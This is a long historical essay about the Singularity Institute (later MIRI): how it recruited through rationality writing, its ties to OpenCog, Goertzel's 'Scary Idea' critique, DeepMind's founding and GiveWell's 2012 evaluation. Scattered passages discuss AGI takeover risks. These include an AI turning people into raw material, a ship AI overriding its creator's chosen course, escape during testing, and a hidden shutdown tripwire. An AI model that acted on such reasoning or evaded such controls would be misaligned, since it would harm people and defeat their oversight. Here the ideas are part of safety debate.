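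A commenter objected that openness wouldn't spread power, because whoever chose the AI's goals would still control the future, and nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. The government might also take over as soon as it understood what the company had built. These problems are serious, but a secret project would have them too, and the public would have no chance to object to its goals before somebody switched the machine on.

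## Recruiting a team by teaching rationality

The Singularity Institute wanted a handful of exceptional people to design its AI, but for most of its history it couldn't find them. Yudkowsky first looked for them directly. When that failed, he spent years writing about how to think clearly, hoping the right people would read his work and join him.

### The seed AI programmer

Yudkowsky wrote a recruiting page in about 2003, *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, describing the people he wanted. The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes parts of it. He was looking for geniuses, though he thought there might be a few places for "nongeniuses" who could handle programming tasks largely unrelated to the deep problems of AI. He expected tough competition even for those places. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but said he wouldn't hold anyone's "reckless youth"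 against them. He said he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away", because the people he eventually hired would need only a hint.

This filter relied on applicants to judge their own ability, and able people often underrate themselves. In late 2009, Anna Salamon wrote in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* that more than one brilliant, capable person had failed to contact the institute because they weren't sure they were good enough. In the comments, several readers said that Yudkowsky's page had put them off. One was annoyed that Yudkowsky warned for several pages that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and then said they would probably be working in Java.

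Yudkowsky replied that the page was for people who wanted to be on "the Final Programming Team of the End of the World", and that the institute had other jobs. He agreed that the page needed updating. He added that Salamon and Vassar's circle could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

The page also gave trained researchers a reason to dismiss Yudkowsky. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, a machine learning researcher said in 2017 that a crank had clearly written the page, and the blogger at first took it for a parody. Yudkowsky told the blogger that he regarded the page much as a scientist regards an old paper whose conclusions no longer hold up, and he did not retract it.

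In the April 2003 SL4 update, Yudkowsky asked for "extremely bright programmers" and already hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality. Timelines says the book was meant to attract these programmers' attention.

### Teaching the basics first

Over the next three years Yudkowsky published a few separate essays on reasoning, including an introduction to Bayes' rule. Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky used it to write the linked series of posts now known as the Sequences, which he finished in April 2009.

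Eliezer Yudkowsky told John Baez in 2011 that he had spent several years trying to interest others in the work, which he described as "beating my head against the wall". He then decided to start again with the basics, because nobody could follow his advanced arguments without them. He said that AI research can't compete for support with a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases unless the audience understands ideas such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to offer about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Someone who has learned to correct for this might see why an unlikely-sounding danger to everyone deserves more attention than a certain danger to a few animals.

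A blog with a few authors could teach readers, but it wasn't a good place to get to know them. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts, and used his old posts as its first material. The institute's list of accomplishments for that year, quoted by Timelines, calls the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and notes that many visiting fellows first discovered the institute there.

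Yudkowsky was open about this purpose. In his March 2009 essay *Rationality*, he wrote that after years of getting nowhere he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". He accepted that many of them would not be interested in his own project. He suggested that other causes that depend on careful thought, such as atheism and marijuana legalisation, could share the work of teaching people and the supporters it produced. For this to work, each group would have to keep quiet about its own cause much of the time, even if it thought that cause was the best in the world.

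Some readers disliked the arrangement. A commenter on MinibearRex's repost of the essay, *Seq Rerun Rationality*, objected that people who think their project is the best should say so, and that asking everyone not to compare projects is what someone with a bad project would do. Under another LessWrong post, *and say no more of it*, a reader argued that the site should separate from the institute. Someone else suggested inviting other causes to recruit there too, which would have been closer to what Yudkowsky had proposed.

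In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic scientifically. It could reach people who would never read a series of essays on probability. When John Horgan asked him why he wrote fiction, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that nonfiction conveys knowledge, such as a proof of Bayes' rule, while fiction conveys experience, such as what it feels like to use the rule.

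Yudkowsky told Baez that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. The dates are consistent with this, but Thiel's first donations and the first Singularity Summit came several months before *Overcoming Bias*, so his writing can't account for all of the growth.

### Room and board

The institute began taking summer interns in 2008. The next summer, 15 LessWrong users lived together in a house in Santa Clara, with whiteboards and a list of projects. This became the Visiting Fellows programme, for which Salamon invited applications all year round. Fellows got a room, meals and, if needed, airfare, but no salary.

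Salamon's requirements were far broader than Yudkowsky's. She wanted capable people who aspired to rationality and cared about reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster). "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was only one of fourteen optional extras, along with a legal background, marketing skills and being different from the typical LessWrong reader. Fellows could work on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects" of the foundations of AI, write academic papers, improve the LessWrong wiki or make videos about AI risk. At least nineteen people emailed her to apply.

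One fellow, a Swedish software developer, spent five weeks of his holiday in the house in 2009. He worked on the Summit's website, on a forecasting site called The Uncertain Future, and on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton. He later returned to the house and looked for a programming job nearby, so he could donate part of his pay and join more projects. Another former fellow wrote of having "learned a hell of a lot" there, in a comment on *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*.

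By February 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, according to Karnofsky's notes. At that rate a full year would have cost $180,000, over a third of the institute's estimated expenses. The staff told him that it had "almost paid for itself" in donations, which made it a cheap way to meet people. But the plan needed researchers more than donors, and the Swedish developer had become a donor while working elsewhere.

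The fellows of early 2011 spent time on models of friendliness and on updateless decision theory, which is related to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Their programme was due to end in March. The next one, planned for June to mid-August, was called Rationality Bootcamp, so the institute was again putting training first.

### Superhero mathematicians

In the middle of 2012 the institute still had no team. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, listed the main qualities its members would need:

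| Quality | Muehlhauser's reason |
|---|---|
| High intelligence, with mathematical ability at about the level of an olympiad medallist | The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics |
| Trustworthiness | Most of the work would be on AI design, which others could misuse |
| Altruism | The fate of humanity might be in the team's hands |
| Hard work and determination | The research would be very difficult |
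| Deep commitment to reducing AI risk | Google or a hedge fund might otherwise lure people away with dangerous knowledge |
| Unusual rationality | The team would have to avoid philosophical confusion and work well together |

He called people with all of these qualities "superhero mathematicians" and admitted that the number alive might be "very close to 0".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how teaching rationality could make it possible to recruit a team. Suppose 50,000 people have the mathematical ability, and each of the other five qualities occurs in one in ten of them, independently of the rest. The expected number of people with all six is then 50,000 × 0.1^5, or 0.5. If teaching can raise the share who are rational and the share who are committed to one in two each, the expected number rises to 50,000 × 0.5^2 × 0.1^3, or 12.5, which is enough for a small team.

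This was essentially Muehlhauser's plan. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest quality to change, so the institute should start with people who already had it. It would teach them about AI risk and rationality, concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, and pick the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those. It would then try them out for three months and keep the best.

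However, the institute gets the calculation's 12.5 people only if it teaches all 50,000. If its writing and courses reach 2% of them, the number falls to 0.25. A popular website was therefore less useful than it looked unless the best young mathematicians read it.

The institute tried to reach them directly. *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, a companion post, describes SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for secondary-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. SPARC would cost roughly $30,000 and have no classes on existential risk. The institute also wanted to print the first chapters of the Harry Potter story cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading mathematics and computer science departments.

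By then the institute was turning its teaching work into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The institute had called the project "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until it announced the new name in May 2012. Muehlhauser wanted the split so that the institute could concentrate on AI safety. CFAR could go on teaching people who might later join a Friendly AI team, as well as people who had no interest in AI.

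### Contest winners or researchers?

Muehlhauser's readers objected most to his use of mathematics contests. One reader estimated that the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, would supply fewer than 500 candidates a year. Medallists have also practised, often with a tutor's help, on problems that somebody else has already solved. The institute needed people who could work out what the problem was, which Yudkowsky expected to be the hardest part.

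Muehlhauser answered that he meant a level of ability, which people could show in other ways. He asked for better predictors, and a reader suggested original research in mathematics. Another reader replied that few young people have had the chance to do any, and that a student's success often depends on an adviser who chose the problem and guided the work.

Paul Christiano, an olympiad silver medallist and research associate of the institute, defended contests as an early sign of general intelligence. He said they produced far fewer false positives than almost anything else available before a research career begins. He also pointed out that most people with this level of ability have no medal and that some medallists fall below it, and he called himself "a very marginal IMO medalist".

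One critic estimated that a secondary-school student or new undergraduate would need another five to ten years of study before doing basic research. A supporter replied that the institute could use those years to interest the student in rationality and AI risk. This would suit an institute with plenty of time, but if rivals have a 3% chance of success each year, as in the earlier example, there is a 26% chance that one of them succeeds within ten years.

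Another reader thought mathematicians were the wrong people to recruit. He pointed to the Wright brothers, who succeeded with a wind tunnel and very little mathematics, and said the institute should look for the kind of inventor who would otherwise build an AGI first. When someone offered Alan Turing and John von Neumann as counterexamples, he replied that engineers had built the early computers, including Tommy Flowers, who designed Colossus, and Konrad Zuse, who built the Z3. His examples are a good argument against expecting mathematicians to build the first AGI. They matter less for the research Muehlhauser was hiring for, because the institute wanted to finish the theory before it built anything.

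The institute could have avoided the wait by hiring established researchers, but secrecy and its poor academic reputation made this difficult. According to Shulman, nobody on its staff had a doctorate. One reader imagined a potential donor backing away after learning that the institute was training secondary-school students because it couldn't find researchers it trusted, that the project leader had written a fine Harry Potter story, and that all the results were secret.

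### Selecting for agreement

Requiring deep commitment to the cause could also exclude people who had good reasons to reject the plan. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out that a person with the right abilities might conclude that the risk was low, or that the institute's work did nothing to reduce it. If everyone able to do the work reached one of these conclusions and refused, there would be no suitable recruits.

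Even if the plan was broadly right, hiring only people it had already convinced could make its flaws harder to find. Suppose a capable outsider has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw. In a team of ten such people, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If the team is instead ten people already convinced by the plan, each with a 3% chance of noticing, that falls to 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

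Wei Dai made a related objection. He thought a highly rational person would probably see AI risk as the best thing to work on, but would be fairly unsure of this and ready to change their mind. If he had to choose, he would take the more rational candidate over the more altruistic one. He also wanted people who strongly suspect that every idea has a hidden flaw.

Dai worried most about philosophy. The institute seemed to want one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, surrounded by mathematicians, and Dai asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes. Yudkowsky had told Baez that he knew practically no advanced mathematics by a real mathematician's standard. The recruits could therefore check his proofs better than he could, but they would be less able to tell whether he had proved the right thing. Dai thought the institute shouldn't build a team if it couldn't recruit a second person like Yudkowsky.

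The institute's supporters had some answers. The Swedish fellow said that people in the house didn't have to share the institute's beliefs and discussed their disagreements as thoroughly as anyone could wish. Shulman said he wanted to select people who were ready to re-evaluate the project as well as make progress on it. He put more weight on their rationality and motives than on scientific talent, because talent makes people better at doing harm as well as good. He also suggested background checks.

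But all of these people had stayed. Someone who found the arguments weak at first would probably have stopped reading long before applying for a fellowship, so the fellows' experience is weak evidence about the critics the institute lost. LessWrong also had trouble with dissent. In *A question of rationality*, a commenter complained that members admitted a question was valid but dismissed it because they disliked the person who had asked it.

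### Who came

Around the end of 2011, Dai observed that *Overcoming Bias* and LessWrong had apparently not brought the institute a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. Shulman didn't dispute this. He said more and more talented people were showing interest, and some were taking doctorates in AI, but there wasn't much of a research team for them to join. Yudkowsky was the person who could have started one, but he was busy writing, partly to recruit people for it.

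Shulman was still fairly confident that, with abundant funding, the institute could gradually assemble a competent team from people he already knew. Some of them had performed at a level of 1 in 100,000 or better in mathematics contests. He was less confident that it could recruit enough world-class people to make up a large share of the talent working on AGI, which would have given it a better chance of building AGI first.

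The method had brought in other kinds of help, including Muehlhauser, who wrote for LessWrong. Some people who joined the site's discussions of decision theory became research associates, who worked with the institute from outside. One of them, Christiano, helped improve the tiling agents result in November 2012.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares both wrote on LessWrong before MIRI hired them as full-time research fellows in 2014, and Soares became executive director the next year. So Yudkowsky's 2003 idea did eventually work, but it took eleven years, and by then MIRI had a different strategy.

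Teaching rationality helped with fundraising sooner than with recruiting. Timelines reports that several of the institute's larger donors first encountered the institute through the Harry Potter story. Its staff told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's arguments, and had become a donor when he couldn't find one.

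Yudkowsky's ideas also reached some AI developers. In the conversation published by GiveWell, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". The institute's staff said in 2011 that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community and might soon hire another. Muehlhauser listed this kind of move as a danger. One of his readers thought it could be an advantage, because a former colleague at Google could warn the institute if the company did something reckless.

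The best data on wider influence come from a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of people who were doing, or might do, work on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy asked how they had first come across effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) or related ideas such as rationality and existential risk. A somewhat larger share had come through LessWrong or the Harry Potter story than in a broader survey of effective altruists that year. Their median age at first contact was 20, which suggests that Muehlhauser was right to aim at students.

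The survey can't show how well the writings served the original plan. The median year of first contact was 2015, two years after the institute changed its name, and few of the respondents would have been candidates for a seed AI team. Open Philanthropy invited mainly people it already considered promising, and leaders of MIRI and CFAR were among those who advised on the survey's design. The survey also can't show who would have found the subject without Yudkowsky, or how many researchers he put off.

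### Five years of writing

The biggest drawback of this approach was how much of Yudkowsky's time it took. From late 2006 until at least the end of 2011, he spent much of his time on blog posts, the Harry Potter story and the planned books. He had still not started the year of mathematics he wanted to do before returning to the theory.

Whether this was worth it depends on how much the recruits would speed up the research. Suppose Yudkowsky would need 20 years without them, and rivals have a 3% chance of success each year. If he starts at once, he has a 54% chance of finishing first. If he writes for five years and then leads a team that works twice as fast as he would alone, he finishes after 15 years and the chance rises to 63%. If the team is only a fifth faster, he needs almost 22 years and the chance falls to 52%. The five years of writing break even if the recruits make the research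 a third faster.

This was a reasonable gamble when he made it, since one person was very unlikely to finish the work alone and he had already asked for colleagues without finding them. But the calculated gain depended on the team being ready when the five years were over, and at the end of 2011 it wasn't. The book he had proposed in 2003 took until 2015, when MIRI published his collected essays as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

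## OpenCog and the institute's dealings with other AGI researchers

In 2008, while Yudkowsky was writing essays to attract recruits, the Singularity Institute helped to fund and start OpenCog, an AGI project that already had code and was led by Ben Goertzel. OpenCog made its code open source, welcomed volunteers and did not wait for a proof that its AI would keep its goals. This approach conflicted with most of what the institute had come to believe about building AGI safely.

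### Goertzel as director of research

Goertzel had run AGI projects far larger than the institute's. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography from this period, says he founded Webmind, a "thinking-machine company" with more than 120 employees. He then ran Novamente, which worked on software for answering questions in ordinary language. He became the institute's director of research in 2007. That year the institute also rewrote the purpose stated on its tax form to include building a community of AGI researchers as well as an AGI.

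OpenCog began with a grant from the institute and a large body of code and designs that Novamente had developed from 2001 to 2007, according to Timelines. Eleven interns worked on it in the summer of 2008, funded by Google Summer of Code, which pays people to contribute to open-source software.

OpenCog's design combined several kinds of AI that shared a memory. This memory was a network of linked concepts, and each link could carry an estimate of how likely it was to be true and how much evidence supported it. If the program controlled a virtual dog that was learning to fetch, its reasoning system might infer that a stick is enough like a ball to be worth chasing. A second system, MOSES, could search for a good sequence of movements by varying small programs and keeping the ones that worked best. A third would shift the computer's effort to the stick from whatever it had been processing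 before. Goertzel expected each system to help the others when they got stuck.

OpenCog's approach resembles the piling up of useful algorithms that Yudkowsky had warned about in 2006. Goertzel did have a theory of how the parts would work together, but it did not include a proof about the AI's goals.

Tyler Emerson, the executive director, was the one who wanted the partnership. A member of the institute later wrote on LessWrong that Emerson had thought funding one of Goertzel's projects was a good idea, and was willing to call Goertzel's title a mistake on Emerson's part. Goertzel had a doctorate and a long list of publications, and could supply the code and credentials that critics found lacking at the institute.

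People have since disagreed about how much of the institute's research Goertzel directed. The Lifeboat biography says he was responsible for the whole research division. Timelines says he worked only on projects related to OpenCog, and a member of the institute added that he never received a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas. The narrower account is more plausible, because Yudkowsky's essays and his work on decision theory had little to do with OpenCog. A reader replied that Goertzel's title was bound to confuse people. In 2020, after the partnership had ended, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Artificial General Intelligence* still introduced him as MIRI's former director of research.

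After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute gave OpenCog less attention. Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010 but stayed on as an adviser. In its tax form for that year, the institute put developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI first. In *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, Alexander Kruel asked Goertzel which charity he would give $100,000 to. Goertzel chose OpenCog because he knew it could use the money for research towards beneficial AGI. He wanted much the same future as the institute but had a different idea of how to reach it.

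The institute might have used OpenCog to test its ideas about goals. But OpenCog's virtual dog, which learned to fetch, didn't rewrite its own reasoning, and the institute's hardest problem was how a machine can do that safely.

### The Scary Idea

In October 2010, Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, explained where he parted from the institute. He accepted that AGI might be a danger to humanity's survival. The "Scary Idea" was the much stronger claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it Friendly will probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and hadn't found a clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself and answered each part:

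| Step in the argument | Goertzel's objection |
|---|---|
| Most possible minds would not care about people | Nobody will pick a mind at random, because people will design the AGI and teach it |
| Human values are so complex and fragile that an AGI with roughly human values could still go badly wrong | Human values are already vague and always changing, and people know them more by experience than by rules |
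| An advanced AGI will probably have a hard takeoff, gaining intelligence too fast for people to stop it | This is possible, but unlikely before an AGI has clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and the way there should be gradual |
| A hard takeoff will probably be fatal unless the design is provably Friendly | Nobody has shown that this is probable, and such a proof may not be possible |

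Goertzel preferred to build simple AGIs, experiment with them and use the results to develop a theory of how to make AGIs ethical. He thought people were unlikely to work out such a theory before they had seen an AGI.

His first objection is fair, since an AGI that people have designed and taught is not a random mind. But designers can still get the values wrong. One LessWrong reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood the second step. In this reader's view, the main difficulty was writing down roughly human values in the first place, and most AGI programmers seemed to underestimate it.

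Another reader thought that an AI with vague, changing goals would at some point realise that a successor with precise, fixed goals would serve its present wishes better, and would build one. Whatever it wanted at that moment would then be permanent. If a child's values froze at six, for example, they would include a good deal of kindness but not much about justice. Goertzel's plan to teach an AGI gradually therefore depends on finishing the lessons before the AGI can build such a successor.

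A reader who went further than Goertzel argued that any sufficiently intelligent machine would cooperate with people because it would gain more that way in the long run. Others cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can help both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 paperclips or write 10 letters in an hour, while a person can make one paperclip or write one letter. The AI gives up 10 paperclips for each letter it writes, so it gains by trading a person five paperclips for a letter.

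The reply was that this argument compares trading with people only to ignoring them, and leaves out using them as raw material. If the AI can turn the person's body and food into another machine that makes 100 paperclips an hour, it gains far more than the five it saves on each letter. People rarely have this option with their trading partners, so human history gives little reason to expect trade to protect us.

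### Testing, proof and delay

Readers argued longest about whether programmers could test an AGI instead of proving it safe. One pointed out that untested parts of a program nearly always contain bugs, and that the part that stops an AGI from killing everyone is hard to test. A sceptic answered that new operating systems don't crash at once because companies test them before release, and asked why AGI developers wouldn't do the same.

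Both valued testing, but they had different dangers in mind. A team can safely test an AGI's memory or language system separately, but running the whole program is dangerous if it might start improving itself during the test. The sceptic thought anyone able to build an AGI could also build a secure place to run it, with more than one person guarding against its escape.

The team also could not rely on the AGI to correct its own mistakes, since it might not agree about what a mistake was. One reader recalled a science fiction story in which a ship's AI knows that its creator wants to reach the stars, so when he sets a course for a planet, it treats the course as an error and corrects it.

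Goertzel responded to the testing problem by arguing that early AGIs would be too weak to do much harm. This makes the experiments safer but less informative, because a child-level AGI that behaves well may behave differently once nobody can stop it. Researchers would still need a reason to think that its good behaviour would last.

The readers also disagreed about how rigorous a project should be. One described the risk as U-shaped, because a team with too little rigour would build something dangerous and a team with too much would finish after a careless rival. Supporters of proof replied that safe designs were so rare that any other approach had almost no chance of finding one.

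A calculation with invented numbers shows where they disagreed. Suppose a team that insists on proof has only a 1% chance of finishing first but is certain to build a safe AGI if it does, while a team that relies on experiments has a 50% chance of finishing first. The second team is more likely to produce a safe AGI if its design has more than a 2% chance of being safe (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01). Goertzel thought the chance was much higher than that, while the institute thought it was practically zero. Neither the essay nor its replies gave a way to measure that chance.

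One reader suggested a compromise in which a team would build AGIs somewhat cleverer than the best human researchers, with IQs of perhaps 180 to 220, and keep them from improving themselves. These AGIs would design a Friendly AI and prove it safe, and the team would start the self-improving version only after people had checked the proof. The reader thought that a year's lead over reckless projects would make this safer than refusing to build any AGI without a proof. When asked how to limit an AI's IQ, the reader proposed keeping it in a box until the proof was ready. The plan also requires people to check a proof written by AGIs cleverer than they are, and a subtly wrong definition of "safe" would be hard to spot.

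### The missing document

Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down was harder for the institute's supporters to answer. When a reader asked for a single link, someone suggested Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk and his blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*. The chapter was 44 pages long and did not set out the argument step by step, and the post gave his conclusions without his reasons. They were the closest Yudkowsky had come to a reply, although he had written both before Goertzel's essay.

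A reader who donated to the institute wanted more than a list of premises. He asked for the probabilities of fast and slow takeoffs, research by people outside the institute, and an explanation of how an AI confined to a computer would get control of factories. He said he was trying to find the best arguments against the institute before more famous critics did. Another reader told him that rhetorical questions were a poor way to argue, and much of the exchange that followed was about his manner.

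Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, took a different approach in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* began with beliefs the two men shared, including that people could use technology to avoid involuntary death and that humanity was on a risky course. Goertzel had also called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. This puzzled one LessWrong reader, who wondered whether Goertzel was almost certain that his own AI would cause the good kind of explosion or didn't see why the risk alarmed anyone.

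Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) eventually set out the case for danger at length, but Goertzel still wasn't persuaded. Goertzel (2015), in an article also called *Superintelligence*, disputed Bostrom's arguments and reviewed Yudkowsky's collected essays. So the earlier lack of a clear document had made the argument harder to judge, but it was not the main reason Goertzel rejected it.

### Mailing lists and Summits

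The institute had been trying to influence other AI projects since its first year. In April 2001 it announced on the Foresight Institute's site that it was "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI" to these projects, and two months later it published its guidelines for developers. Much of the contact after that was public argument.

Yudkowsky's draft chapter on global risk criticized Bill Hibbard's work, and in June 2006 Hibbard objected. Yudkowsky told him, in an email copied to four mailing lists, that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes but Hibbard had published the one Yudkowsky wanted to quote. That is a reasonable way to choose an example, but it gave other researchers little encouragement to publish their own ideas about safety.

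The Singularity Summit was a friendlier place to meet. The institute held seven Summits between 2006 and 2012, first in the Bay Area and from 2009 alternately in New York and San Francisco. They attracted people who would never have joined SL4. In a post GiveWell published in June 2010, one writer did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors but thought it a shame that many people laughed off the risks of AI. The writer planned to attend that year's Summit and encouraged readers to consider going too.

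Joshua Fox thought the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute and was glad when Singularity University bought it. He was right that a conference about accelerating technology did nothing to solve the problem of stable goals. But the Summit let the institute meet people who were building AI, and one of those meetings had large consequences.

### Looks, Legg and DeepMind

Moshe Looks told AI developers at a conference in Oxford that they should listen to Yudkowsky. Looks had developed MOSES, the program-learning part of OpenCog, before he went to Google, so his support is good evidence that someone could take Yudkowsky's warnings seriously while working on an AGI design much like Goertzel's.

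Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, and the institute's Canadian sister organisation gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research on machine superintelligence. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco that August, where they made contact with Peter Thiel, the institute's largest donor. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Jaan Tallinn also invested. Google bought the company in 2014.

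DeepMind followed the course Legg had defended against Yudkowsky in 2008, building learning systems first and studying how to make them safe as it went along. So the institute's conference and donors helped launch a company that aimed to build AGI without the proof the institute considered essential. DeepMind would probably have found other investors, but it might have grown more slowly.

### What the developers learned

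Tallinn gave the most direct evidence of what the institute's outreach had achieved. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a phone call followed by several weeks of emails, he said developers of narrow AI were usually unaware of the safety problem. When they were aware of it, he said, he could often trace that to the institute. He valued the Summit for spreading these ideas. He knew of only two to five research groups that shared the institute's concern about safety.

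His evidence is limited because he was a donor describing his own conversations, and people who already knew the institute's ideas may have been more willing to talk to him about safety. But the standard textbook gives it some support. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky, so students could now meet the idea in an ordinary university course.

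In 2011 a developer who accepted Yudkowsky's warnings would have found a great deal written about why the problem was hard, but almost no tools to install. Tallinn thought tools were clearly more valuable than awareness of the problem, and he wanted the institute to try building some. He suggested, among other things, a tripwire that an AGI wouldn't notice and that would shut it down if it began to behave unexpectedly.

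Holden Karnofsky doubted that even a finished theory would make much difference, and suggested that it might have practically no effect on what the eventual builders of AGI did. Dario Amodei, who joined the phone call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that if nobody knew what the bomb looked like, attempts to defuse it might be what was most likely to set it off.

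The earlier example of thirty rival groups shows how this could happen. At their combined risk of 3% a year, the careful team had a 54% chance of finishing first. If outreach persuades ten of them to stop, the yearly risk falls to 2% and the careful team's chance rises to 67%. But if the publicity also helps create one well-funded company with a 1% chance of building AGI each year, the risk returns to 3% and the gain disappears. The outreach then helps only if the new company is more likely to make its AGI safe than the groups that stopped.

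## GiveWell's evaluation of 2012 and the replies

Holden Karnofsky set out his doubts about the value of Friendly AI theory in a long public evaluation of the institute. GiveWell had looked for effective charities mainly in a few areas such as international aid, but people kept asking it about the Singularity Institute, and a new project, GiveWell Labs, allowed it to consider any kind of charity. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) announced in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* that GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought its work would probably not affect the risk from AI, and that if it did, it would increase the risk.

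### From the first interview to the verdict

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they weren't asking GiveWell for a recommendation, so he wanted to know whether to tell existing donors to keep giving (a "hold," in stock market terms) or to stop (a "sell"). He agreed that unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a Friendly AI would be enormously valuable if somebody built it first. But he saw little sign that this team could build one. He wanted to see patents, publications or products, such as a better speech recognition or translation program, because he thought a group with rare insight into intelligence should be able to make something that others had tried and failed to make.

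The staff replied that knowledge useful for building any AGI could be dangerous to release. They also said they had changed direction several times, and gave Flare as an example of a project that might have impressed people if Yudkowsky hadn't decided it addressed the wrong problem. Karnofsky accepted this explanation but said that as an outsider he would wait for achievements.

Karnofsky and the institute's staff both rejected one argument for donating, so the institute had to show that it had a real chance of success. Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if that chance was infinitesimal. If a donation had a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^16 future lives, for example, it would save 10,000 lives on average, which no ordinary charity could match. Philosophers and LessWrong users call this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging", because anyone can demand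 your money by promising a large enough reward.

The staff had mentioned Jaan Tallinn as an impressive supporter, and Karnofsky thought talking to him was the best next step. They spoke on 10 May, with Dario Amodei on the line, and exchanged emails until 24 June. In the published transcript, *Phone conversation* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn puts the chance of AGI within two decades at 10% or more, and Karnofsky finds this reasonable. They disagreed about what an AGI would be like and whether anybody could usefully prepare for it in 2011.

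Amodei suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon discover something that changed everyone's idea of an intelligent system. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and expected more from neuroscientists and AGI startups. Amodei's guess has held up well. The large neural networks behind today's leading systems draw heavily on research at big technology companies, and they are very different from the seed AI described in the institute's papers.

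Amodei also commented on a draft of the 2012 post. So did Luke Muehlhauser, who said Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. The institute sent him 13,940 words, in a post by Yudkowsky about tool AI, Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, and a long comment about improvements to its management.

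### Would an expertly checked AI be safe?

Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine that the institute had built an AGI and written a formal argument that the AGI's goal was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He thought the chance of a disaster would still be over 90% if the institute then switched the AGI on.

Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai's warning that the proof or the definition of safety might be wrong, and said it understated the danger. The programmers might encode their values perfectly and then discover that those values lead to terrible results. Or the AI might have a good goal but a mistaken picture of the world, and nobody would find out until the AI had already changed a great deal. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when people can't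 test and correct them along the way.

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. He argued that a human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so people want a limited number of things and there is a limited number of traps to find. He said he would be fairly relaxed about the result if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. He also repeated that proof was necessary but no guarantee, and that most of the safety would come from proving the right thing.

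Even a limited number of traps can be too many. If there are 50 and the team has a 95% chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding them all is 0.95^50, or about 8%, which is close to Karnofsky's estimate. With a 99% chance for each, the chance of avoiding them all rises to 61%. Neither man could say which figure was closer to the truth. But Yudkowsky concedes much of Karnofsky's point when he sets the condition that wrong guesses carry no penalty, because the institute expected to get only one try.

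Muehlhauser replied that the institute had always considered Friendly AI extremely hard and claimed only to reduce the risk. If every other project had a 99% chance of killing everyone, he argued, a careful team with a 90% chance would be ten times as likely to succeed. He thought the first objection mattered only if there was a safer way to build an AGI, as Karnofsky's second objection claimed. Karnofsky had one in mind, but he did not accept that the first objection depended on it. Even if his idea failed, he answered, better tools and more knowledge might later lead to a safer method that nobody had thought of yet.

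### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. Drivers who don't like the route can change the settings or ignore it.

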